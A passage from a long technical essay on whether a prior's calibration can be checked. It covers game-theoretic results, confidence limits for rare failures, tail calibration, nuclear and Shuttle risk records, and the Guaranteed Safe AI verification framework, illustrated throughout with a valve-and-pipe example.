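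The proof uses the Banach–Mazur game, in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a finite string of days. Let *A* be the set of sequences on which the forecasting system is high-low calibrated. Player 1 wins if the sequence belongs to *A*, and Player 2 wins otherwise. By a theorem of Oxtoby's, *A* is meagre exactly when Player 2 has a winning strategy.

On each of her turns, Player 2 plays the snow opponent until the average error is at least 0.25 on the days with forecasts below one half, or at most −0.25 on the remaining days, and then ends her turn. She can always reach one of these targets. Suppose that 100 days have passed when her turn begins. Each of them counts against her by at most 0.5, and each day she adds counts for her by at least 0.5. Once either group has three times as many new days as old ones, its average error has reached her target, and this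 happens within 300 days. Player 1 can bring the averages back toward zero on the next turn, but Player 2 then repeats her strategy. In at least one group, the average error therefore reaches 0.25 in size infinitely often, so it does not go to zero. Player 2 wins, and *A* is meagre.

There are only countably many computable forecasting systems, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre. A typical sequence therefore defeats them all.

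Dawid's theorem and Belot's are consistent, because the set of sequences on which a prior is calibrated has probability one under that prior and is also meagre. Belot points out in a companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), that every prior on such a space has sets like this. He objects to a theory of rationality that requires people to be certain of success at a task on which failure is typical.

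*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) replies that the topological standard is self-defeating, because it demands extreme opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. In the Banach–Mazur game, Player 2 can also push the overall frequency of snow above 0.75 on one turn and below 0.25 on the next, so in a typical sequence the frequency never settles down. Someone who took "typical" to mean "probable" would have to be certain that no coin has a stable long-run frequency of heads. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* objects that this reply attributes to Belot stronger conditions than he needs.

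Belot's result is weaker than it sounds for someone judging a proved bound, because a meagre set can have any probability from zero to one. Dawid's answer is no stronger, because its probability of zero comes from the kind of prior whose calibration is in question. Neither gives the insurer a probability that the prior is wrong about pipes.

Schervish objected to the whole debate on more practical grounds. In a comment quoted in the forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, he argued that the purpose of induction is to adjust our uncertainty in light of the past, and that it is unclear whether calibration has any role in this. Belot likewise grants that a pragmatic statistician has no special problem here. Nobody opens a valve infinitely often, and no finite record settles a limit, but both sides of the argument have finite versions. Under any prior, the average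 error over 10,000 test days has a variance of at most 1/40,000, so the prior gives a probability of at most 1% to an average error of 0.05 or more. The snow opponent produces an average error of at least 0.5 in one of the two groups from the first day on.

### Forecasts that the opponent cannot see

The snow opponent has to know the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on any sequence, with probability as close to one as desired. The opponent may know the forecaster's method, all past forecasts and outcomes, and even the probabilities with which the forecaster will draw today's forecast. But the forecast drawn must stay hidden until the weather is fixed, because randomising does not help if the opponent can see the draw.

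Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster's loss is the calibration error. If the opponent had to reveal a strategy, possibly random, in advance, the forecaster could work out the chance of snow each day and announce it, rounded to a multiple of 1/*k*. This keeps the error small if *k* is large and the game is long. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, who reveals a strategy first does not matter when both players may randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that does as well against every opponent.

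A forecaster needs very little randomness to stay calibrated against an opponent who chooses the weather. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a method that randomizes only between two nearly equal forecasts, so the opponent can still predict the forecast almost exactly. If a coin toss decides between 0.49 and 0.51, an opponent who must choose the weather before the toss cannot make it snow only when the forecast is 0.49.

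This does answer Oakes, but the forecaster achieves it without learning anything about the weather. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call the technique "backcasting" because each new forecast is chosen to offset errors in the existing record. Harder tests would not expose the problem, since Vovk and Shafer (2005) showed that randomised forecasts can pass any given battery of statistical tests. A good record obtained this way describes only past forecasts and offers no protection when someone is about to take an irreversible action.

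The condition on what the opponent sees is also hard to meet in the suggester-verifier design, because the suggester ordinarily has to know a probability to prove an inequality about it. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) deals with forecasts that leak in advance by pooling days with nearly equal forecasts before comparing them with the outcomes. A forecaster can guarantee this smoothed calibration without randomising, even if everyone knows the forecast beforehand. In the snow table, forecasts of 3/7 and 1/2 would count largely together, and the errors would cancel.

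Foster and Hart justify the pooling by saying that people should act in much the same way on nearly equal forecasts, but a verifier applies a sharp threshold. In the valve example, it lets the agent open the valve only when the burst probability is at or below 0.05. An opponent could make the pipes fail on exactly the mornings when the forecast is at or below 0.05. To stay calibrated in the smoothed sense, the forecasts would then have to gather around 0.05, with about 5% of them at or below it. The agent would open the valve only on those mornings, and a pipe would burst every time, so opening it would have a real value of 0 despite a proved value of at least 0.95.

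### Prior weight on the truth

Dawid described one situation in which a Bayesian's confidence is justified. If the data come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the prior spreads probability over a suitable family that includes this distribution, then the forecasts approach the true chances and will in fact be calibrated.

The argument is simplest when the prior is a weighted mixture of separate hypotheses and the true one has weight *w* > 0. The prior then assigns any record at least *w* times its true probability, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the prior's is therefore at most ln(1/*w*). On average, this logarithm equals the sum of the daily Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far each forecast is from the true chance and are zero only if the two agree. The total error over an unlimited future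 is therefore finite, and, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* concludes, the forecasts converge to the true chances.

Suppose the plant's prior gives weight 0.999 to a burst rate of 0.001 and weight 0.001 to the true rate, 0.05. Each opening then raises the log odds of the true rate by 0.148 on average, from a starting value of −ln 999 = −6.9, so the two rates become equally probable after about 47 openings, with two or three bursts among them. That is fast enough for an operator with spare pipes, but not for one who cannot survive the first burst. If the prior instead gives all its weight to 0.001, no number of bursts will change the next forecast.

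The prior never gives more than probability 1/2 to what the snow opponent does next, so it gives the opponent's first *n* days a probability of at most 1/2^*n* and the whole sequence probability zero. No prior can avoid this by giving every sequence positive probability, because there are uncountably many sequences and only countably many of them can have positive probability.

A prior over a continuous range, such as all burst rates between 0 and 1, gives each single rate probability zero, so the condition has to be about neighbourhoods. *Bayesian Orgulity* reviews what Freedman proved in the 1960s for repeated independent trials. With finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. This covers burst or no burst if the rate is constant and the openings are independent. With infinitely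 many possible outcomes, a prior can meet this condition and the posterior can still concentrate more and more on a particular wrong answer as data accumulate. In the topological sense, most priors that spread their probability over the whole space fail for most truths, although some special priors succeed for all of them.

Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, the posterior converges to the truth for all truths except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. But the theorem again relies on the prior to determine which exceptions count. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) repeats a standard criticism, that a prior with all its probability on one value satisfies the theorem, yet its posterior doesn't converge to the truth if the truth is any other value. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) concludes that Doob's theorem may satisfy a Bayesian,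 but anyone who wants convergence at the actual truth must restrict the choice of prior. Schwartz gave such a restriction in 1965. One of its conditions is that the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth, meaning the hypotheses that predict almost as well as the truth does. Checking this requires some knowledge of where the truth lies.

Solomonoff's universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, so it includes the truth whenever the truth is computable. It gives weight 2^−*K* to a hypothesis whose shortest program is *K* bits long. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that in any computable environment the total squared error is then at most *K* ln 2, up to a constant, where *K* ln 2 is about 14 for a 20-bit program. But the universal prior is uncomputable, so a real agent can only approximate it, and *Approximate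 Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can lose this guarantee. The proof constructs an approximation with altered predictions only after histories that are very improbable under the universal prior, so it remains close on average. If the true environment is certain to produce those histories, the agent meets every altered prediction. Its total error can then grow in proportion to 2^*K* instead of *K*, and 2^*K* is about a million for a 20-bit program.

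## Testing probabilities of rare events against a record

A calculation that uses only the prior cannot show that the prior fits the pipes, so the owner has to compare it with a record of how pipes have performed. The comparison takes four steps.

1. Fix the event and the break-even probability before looking at any data. The owner writes down what counts as a burst, and that opening the valve pays only if the chance of a burst is below 0.05.
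2. Gather trials under the conditions in which the agent will act, and decide in advance how many.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the chance of a burst, which is the highest value still reasonably compatible with the record.
4. Compare the limit with the break-even probability. If the limit is lower, the record supports opening the valve.

The test is valid only if the owner decides which openings count before seeing the results. Suppose the true chance of a burst is 0.05 per opening, and the owner blames each burst on a bad batch of pipes and restarts the count until there are 59 clean openings in a row. Such a run will eventually occur, on average after about 390 openings and 20 bursts, even though the chance of a burst is still 0.05.

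### The limit after zero failures

If each opening independently bursts a pipe with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean openings is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after a clean record is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For long records the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 20 clean openings the limit is 0.14. After 58 it is 0.0503, and after 59 it is 0.0495, just below the break-even probability. Solving for *n* gives the number of clean openings the owner needs.

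| Chance of a burst to rule out | Clean openings needed | Time at one opening a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (break-even if a burst is worth 0) | 59 | 2 months |
| 0.005 (break-even if a burst is worth −9) | 598 | 20 months |
| 0.001 (the prior's own figure) | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 8,200 years |

The last row is the break-even probability when a burst loses 50,000 units of utility instead of 1 and the gain from opening stays at 0.05. A thousand identical plants could record three million openings in about eight years, but if the true chance of a burst were one in 100,000, they would have about thirty bursts in that time.

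The 95% describes how reliably the test catches an unsafe valve. If the true chance of a burst is 0.05 or more, fewer than 5% of the owners who run the test will see 59 clean openings. A valve that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe.

A good valve can also fail the test, but it usually passes. If its true chance of failure is 0.001 per opening, all 59 openings are clean 94% of the time. Confirming the 0.001 figure itself takes 2,995 clean openings, and if the figure is exactly right, that happens only 5% of the time. A record can therefore support the decision to open the valve much more easily than it can establish a proved value of 0.999.

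The test can continue after a burst if the owner has allowed for it. The limit for any number of bursts, called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of *p* at which a record with that many bursts or fewer would have a 5% chance. Getting the limit below 0.05 takes 93 openings with one burst and 124 with two. The owner has to choose the number of openings beforehand, since extending a failed test of 59 to 93 gives the valve a second chance to pass.

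### When few tests succeed

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) uses records of this size, with between 67 and 158 graded problems for each of seven small language models. The models solve school mathematics problems, and scores predict whether each solution is right. An operator accepts every solution whose score is above some threshold. The procedure uses the graded problems to derive a certificate, which guarantees that at most a target fraction of the accepted solutions are wrong.

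The procedure tests up to 20 thresholds, and each could be wrongly certified by chance. To keep the total chance of a wrong certificate at 10%, it allows each threshold only 0.5%. For an error target of 10%, the zero-failure formula then gives ln 0.005 / ln 0.90 = 50.3, so a certificate needs at least 51 accepted solutions with no errors. A single threshold, fixed in advance, would need 22. For a target of 5%, the minimum is 104, which is more than the entire graded set for four of the seven models.

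As a result, the procedure usually issues no certificate. With the target at three quarters of a model's ordinary error rate, it issued a certificate in at most 10% of attempts for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score. This weakens the certificates it does issue, because the 10% allowance for wrong certificates covers all attempts, including those that end without one. If a procedure issues certificates in a fraction *f* of attempts, up to 0.10/*f* of those certificates can be wrong, and if *f* is 0.10 or less, all of them can be. For example, a procedure that ignored the data and issued a certificate at random one time in twenty would stay within the allowance even if every certificate were wrong.

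Balaji simulated the standard procedure with known error rates to see how often this happens. It issued a wrong certificate in at most 0.3% of all attempts. But in one setting it issued certificates in only 0.4% of attempts, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Most of these errors were small. In the settings with enough failures to judge, the true error rate was typically 4–12% above its target, for example 10.8% instead of 10%.

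The valve test has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 plants run it, and the true chance of a burst is 0.06 at 990 of them and 0.001 at the other ten. About 26 of the 990 bad valves will pass, and about nine of the ten good ones. Nearly three quarters of the valves that pass are not worth opening, even though no bad valve had more than a 3% chance of passing. An owner who hears only about the successes can't see this, so Balaji recommends reporting how often a procedure issues a certificate. Fixing the thresholds from separate data and testing them in a set order also helps, because the procedure no longer has to divide its allowance by 20. At the same target, this raised the share of attempts that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%.

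Even a sound certificate covers only cases like those in the record. At the plant, 59 clean openings in July would be little evidence of a clean opening on a frosty morning. When Balaji applied the thresholds to other sets of questions, the error rate exceeded its target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new questions were harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. Picking the best-scoring of many solutions also raised the error rate.

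### Pooling and betting

The prior gives probabilities to many things besides burst pipes, and most of them are easy to check. Suppose it gives probability 0.001 to each of 2,995 events, such as a gauge sticking or a delivery arriving a day late, and none of them happens. If the events are independent, the owner can be 95% confident that their average chance is below 0.001. This holds even if their individual chances differ, because for a given average, the probability that none of them happens is highest when all the chances are equal.

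But the average can hide the risk from the valve. If 20 of the events each have a true probability of 0.10 and the rest never happen, the average is only 0.0007, and a burst may be one of the 20. Pooling the events therefore assumes that the prior is about as accurate for pipes as for gauges and deliveries.

The other assumption is independence. It failed at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju (2014) considers this example in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. If each generator had a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail that year would be about one in a hundred billion.

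A betting test needs weaker assumptions. If the prior gives a burst a probability of 0.001, a fair bet of 1 unit on a burst pays 1,000. A gambler starts with 1 unit and, before every opening, puts 5% of the current fortune on a burst and 95% on no burst. A burst multiplies the fortune by 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, and an opening without a burst multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.999 = 0.951.

If the prior is right, every bet is fair and the expected fortune stays at 1, so the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Otherwise a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would expect to finish with more than 1, which is impossible with fair bets. A fortune of 20 is therefore evidence against the prior at the 95% level, whenever it occurs. Either a first burst within the first 19 openings or a second within the first 98 is enough.

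The same method can support opening the valve. The gambler now bets against the claim that the chance of a burst is at least 0.05. Staking everything on no burst multiplies the fortune by 1 / 0.95 with each clean opening, so the fortune passes 20 at the 59th, as in the zero-failure test. A single burst would reduce it to zero. A gambler who instead stakes 0.1% of the fortune on a burst each time needs 60 clean openings and can recover from a burst, but reaching 20 after one burst takes 139 openings in all. An owner who had chosen in advance a test that allows one burst would have needed 93.

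Betting requires more openings, but it lets the tester look at the record every day and stop at any time. The openings also need not be independent or equally risky, because each bet only has to be fair given everything that has happened so far. Bets on different events at different odds can all go into one fortune, so betting is a natural way to pool evidence from those events. The gambler must place each bet before seeing the outcome and must guess whether the prior is too high or too low. When the number of trials is fixed, betting has no advantage. Balaji tried a limit derived from bets on all 21 combinations of model and score, and it never did better than the exact binomial limit.

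### Calibration in the tail

Measurements can provide more information than a count of disasters does. Suppose pipes burst at pressures above 150 bar and the plant logs the highest pressure during each opening. A year without a burst may still include several openings above 100 bar, and the prior also assigns a probability to those, which can be checked against the log.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, set two conditions for trusting a forecast at the high end.

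- **Occurrence.** Outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply. The number of times this happens, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities, should approach 1 as the threshold rises.
- **Severity.** Outcomes above the threshold are spread out as the forecasts imply. If a forecast gives 10% to pressures above 100 bar and 5% to pressures above 110, then half of the pressures above 100 should be below 110.

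To check severity when the forecast changes from day to day, Allen and colleagues convert each outcome *y* above the threshold *t* to a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = (F(*y*) − F(*t*)) / (1 − F(*t*))

F(*y*) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than *y*. If the forecasts are right about severity, the values of *z* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Neither condition is enough without the other. A forecast that doubles the probability of every high pressure satisfies the severity condition and fails on occurrence. Severity in turn decides what the record implies about pressures nobody has seen. Suppose 1% of openings exceed 100 bar. If the excess has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 bar, the chance of exceeding 150 is 0.01 × e^−5, or about 0.00007. A heavier tail that starts to fall at the same rate can make it 0.0004, nearly six times as much. (This is the generalized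 Pareto distribution with scale 10 and shape 1/4, from the family that extreme value theory predicts for excesses over a high threshold.)

The usual checks of calibration can miss such errors. Allen and colleagues compared day-ahead rainfall forecasts with measurements from 112 stations in central Europe, using about 81,500 pairs. One method, which corrected the raw forecasts with a logistic distribution, passed the usual check, which tests whether outcomes fall below each forecast's 10% point a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. But its tails were much too light at thresholds of 5 to 15 mm. A method built on a distribution designed for extremes did far better at those thresholds, although the logistic forecasts were about 1% better on the standard measure of accuracy. Allen and colleagues also describe a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under any proper scoring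 rule, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution.

Calibration conditional on the whole forecast distribution implies tail calibration, but checking it takes a lot of data. Checking the tail directly takes less, but relies on the assumption that moderately extreme outcomes resemble disastrous ones. The threshold has to be high enough to make that assumption plausible and low enough to leave some data. The assumption fails if, for example, pipes burst at normal pressure because of a faulty weld, since a record of high pressures won't reveal the fault.

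Forecasters can also train a model to be better calibrated in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on wind speeds at 124 British weather stations by adding a penalty for miscalibration above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that about one measurement in forty exceeds. In the simplest model, the penalty improved tail calibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse. Giving high winds extra weight in the accuracy score instead improved tail calibration by 45% and made overall calibration 14% worse. The two aims conflict because the model cannot represent the true distribution; if it could, one setting would satisfy both. For an agent whose utility depends almost entirely on whether a pipe bursts, the penalty may be worth using. But a proof that also relies on how the valve performs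 on ordinary days would then use probabilities that the penalty had made less well calibrated.

### Judging forecasts by the disasters alone

Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising errors in severity but not in occurrence, and the forecasts became much worse by every other measure. Severity concerns only cases where something extreme happened, and a forecaster can do well on those by always predicting extremes.

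*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A perfect forecaster announces the predictable part, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to it every time. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.61 against the perfect forecaster's 2.12.

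The perfect forecaster does badly on these cases because the highest outcomes mostly had an unusually large unpredictable part, which no honest forecast could have included. Calibration avoids this problem by grouping cases by forecast. It doesn't specify what the forecasts should have been on the mornings when a pipe burst, and a prior that gave 0.9 every day of the year would look best on those mornings.

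People nevertheless judge forecasts this way after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public, and they were not acquitted until 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters should exaggerate their probability, since nobody will check the false alarms. The builders of a prior would have the same incentive if its owner reviewed it only after bursts. If they exaggerated the probability of a burst, their agent would leave the valve shut on mornings when opening it was worthwhile.

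The remedy is to score every case and give extra weight to accuracy about high values. A forecaster is then also penalized for predicting extremes that don't occur, and in the simulation the perfect forecaster again scores best. But such weighting doesn't extract more information from a short record. In experiments by Lerch and colleagues, tests with weighted scores were generally no better than tests with the ordinary logarithmic score at telling a correct forecast from a wrong one. The researchers attribute this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test between two given forecasts uses the ratio of the probabilities the forecasts assigned to the whole record. This ratio is also the fortune of a gambler who bets at one forecast's odds and divides the stakes according to the other forecast's probabilities.

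### The reactor record

In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers list the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and calculate how often the accident should occur. They have long used this method to produce probabilities, much as a prior would supply them to a proof. Raju compared the results with the record. The makers of three new reactor designs predicted between 1 and 7 accidents that damage the reactor's fuel, known as core damage, per ten million reactor-years. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and Raju counts eight accidents in which fuel melted, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The highest predicted rate would give about 0.01 core-damage accidents over the same number of reactor-years.

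The new designs contributed almost nothing to that record, so their makers could answer that these designs are safer than the older ones. Raju allows for this with a model in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. Even then, the probability that the current rate is as low as any of the three predictions is about one in a hundred billion or less. But the model assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50, while the predictions imply a more than thousandfold improvement on the rate up to 1989, which was about one accident per thousand reactor-years. The assumption therefore rules out most of the improvement the makers claim before any data are used.

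The figures for existing reactors allow a fairer test. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US nuclear regulator, gives an average prediction for American plants of about 5 × 10^−5 per reactor-year, or one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Estimates from worldwide accident counts vary from 10^−4 to 2 × 10^−3 because analysts disagree about what to count. Some include experimental reactors, some include only the most severe accidents, and some treat the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident. The table applies the American prediction to the world's 15,247 reactor-years, assuming accidents are independent.

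| What counts as an accident | Number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| Melted fuel, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Melted fuel, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only, once each | 3 | 1 in 24 |

An analyst who chose among these rows after seeing the results could reach almost any verdict. Raju counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. That makes sense for estimating a rate, but one tsunami caused all three, so the second row is the better test of the prediction. The third row leaves out smaller accidents that the prediction may well cover.

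Siu and colleagues reject the comparison because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Predicted rates differ more than tenfold even among American plants, and plants everywhere have changed after past accidents. The American record on its own contains one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one such accident was about 17%, so the record is consistent with the prediction. It doesn't confirm the prediction, though, because the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 1.2 × 10^−3 per reactor-year, some 25 times the predicted rate.

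If no two plants are alike, each has only its own history, and forty years without an accident at one plant give an upper limit of 7% per year. Siu and colleagues prefer the engineers' models for regulation because the models reflect how each plant is built and run today, but such a short record can neither support nor refute a prediction of 5 × 10^−5. They do report good agreement between predicted and observed failure rates for individual components, where pooling is more reasonable. That agreement doesn't test how the models combine failures, which is where the calculation for the Fukushima generators went wrong. Siu and colleagues also say that published uncertainty ranges usually leave out errors in the models themselves, and grant that a large gap between predictions and worldwide counts is a good reason to re-examine the models.

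### The Shuttle record

The Space Shuttle is a simpler case, with one small fleet and no doubt about what counts as a loss. According to a news report on the space history site collectSPACE, managers at the start of the programme put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' figure and 22% by the engineers' figure.

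NASA later recalculated the early risk using lessons from three decades of flights, and arrived at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. These figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but one loss or none would happen about a quarter of the time. The first 25 flights were therefore enough to discredit the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, but too few to show whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The 24 safe flights before the disaster give an upper limit of 12%, which is higher than either recalculated figure. Supporting the managers' estimate would have taken about 300,000 safe flights.

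In July 2005, two years after the loss of the *Columbia*, The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA's rough new estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, more than twice the figure from before that accident. By then the fleet had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. This record is compatible with the estimate, since a risk of 1 in 100 produces two or more losses in 113 flights about 31% of the time.

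But the 113 flights did not all carry the same risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the NASA study behind the recalculated figures, found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the two disasters, once engineers knew what to fix, and at times it rose when the programme gave up safety margin for performance. The rate of 1 in 57 is therefore an average of quite different risks, and anyone using it to estimate the risk of the next launch has to judge which earlier flights still resemble that launch.

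## Taking the probabilities from physical theory

A valve of a new design has no earlier openings to count, and its owner may be unwilling to risk 59 openings to build a record. But given the pressure in a pipe and the depth of a crack in its wall, engineers can calculate whether the pipe will hold, so they might derive the burst probability from physics.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI systems in general. Its framework combines a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The specification can be a bounded utility, so a proved lower bound on expected utility fits the framework.

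Dalrymple and colleagues want theory because tests provide little evidence about untested conditions, and powerful AI is likely to create such conditions. They use bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers could also check their theory against thousands of bridges, and the owner of a new kind of valve does not have that many examples.

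### From a black box to physical law

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it. The last column applies their levels to the plant.

| Level | World model | Source of the burst probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Simulated openings, by rules nobody can read |
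| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made | A mixture of learned models, which should include the engineers' own |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of cracks and pressure that engineers have checked throughout |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | The engineers' model, plus a proof that it agrees with the physics of steel |
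| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None needed |

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows every outcome the detailed model allows. When the engineers' formula treats the pipe wall as uniform steel, it is sound only if it never rules out a burst that could happen in the real, uneven metal. The valve cannot reach Level 5 because pipes burst in some possible worlds. Level 5 suits properties of the software alone, such as that the controller never sends two contradictory commands. A system can mix levels, with strict models of its own sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

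Level 4 assumes that the laws of physics are right. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that physics is unfinished, but they see good reason to think the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears to make no difference to present AI systems. They therefore add to the specification a requirement that the system never leave the conditions in which the theory is known to be accurate. If the engineers' formula holds only below 150 bar, the proof must also show that opening the valve keeps the pressure below 150 bar. The main obstacle at this level is the enormous amount of computation required, which they hope to reduce by building models in layers, as physicists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

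Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Such facts are initial conditions and have to come from observation.

The same is true of the pipes. Suppose we know from physics that a pipe bursts exactly when its deepest crack exceeds 2 mm. The burst probability is then the probability of a crack deeper than 2 mm, which depends on how the factory made the pipe and how long it has rusted. To support a burst probability below one in a thousand, the owner would need 2,995 inspections that find no such crack, the same as the number of valve openings without a burst that would be needed. The theory still helps a good deal, because the owner can measure cracks safely instead of opening the valve, which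 may be dangerous.

### Errors that build up over time

World models will contain errors, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to allow for them. Another footnote gives a simple case. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for *n* steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

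(1 − ε)^*n*

For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. So if a model is right 99.9% of the time at each step, a proof of safety over a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety.

| Steps | Guarantee for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

A guarantee of 0.99 over a thousand steps would require ε to be about one in 100,000.

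The multiplication is valid if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε only limits the overall chance of an error at each step, every run could contain exactly one error among its thousand steps, so the guarantee falls to 1 − *n*ε, which here is zero. The real chance of success may be much higher than either figure, because a wrong prediction need not lead to a burst. Also, if one misunderstanding about steel causes all the errors, they will tend to occur together, and most runs will have none.

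Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the time horizon by approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe mode, unless the verifier approves it again. Each period of ten steps then has a guarantee of 0.99. But a hundred periods together have a guarantee of only 0.37, unless someone notices the model's errors between periods and corrects them. Someone can catch an error in time if a pipe leaks slowly, but not if it bursts at the first opening.

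The formula also requires a value for ε. We cannot derive it from the model, for the same reason that we cannot show that a prior is calibrated from the prior alone.

### How complete the model has to be

The critic Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build such models for the dangers that matter most. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that a proof about the real world would require detailed measurements of its initial state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the framework, quotes his example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that the program would run as designed, but they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

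Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has answered that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together provide complete rules for ordinary conditions. The engineering disciplines have their own formal models, grounded in experiments and in that physics. Engineers can also design new systems to be provably safe, which is easier than verifying existing ones.

This answers the objection about fundamental laws better than the one about usable models. To calculate the strength of a weld, engineers choose approximations that suit the problem and fit them to measurements, rather than starting from the Standard Model. Part of the burst probability therefore still comes from recorded data.

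*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a different defence, that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it without using the actual temperature or the complete initial state that an exact prediction would need. The model then covers more possibilities than can really occur, which the post calls a sound overapproximation. The post also argues that we don't have to choose between certainty and mere estimates, since one can prove, for instance, that the chance of overheating is at most 1%.

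At the plant, the engineers could replace the burst probability of 0.001 with "at most 0.01". Opening the valve would still have a proved value of at least 0.99, well above the fallback's 0.95, and the proof would tolerate a tenfold error in the original figure. At "at most 0.06" there would be no proof, and the valve would stay shut. Overapproximation therefore costs some opportunities, and "at most 0.01" still has to be true of the real pipes. (The post also recommends models with several possible distributions, which lead to proofs that hold for a whole set of priors.)

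As further protection, the post proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a cautious backup when the two don't match. Its example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation has no certified error bound, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. A monitor could detect when the real ball stopped behaving as simulated, and discovering such an error through a missed ball would do little harm.

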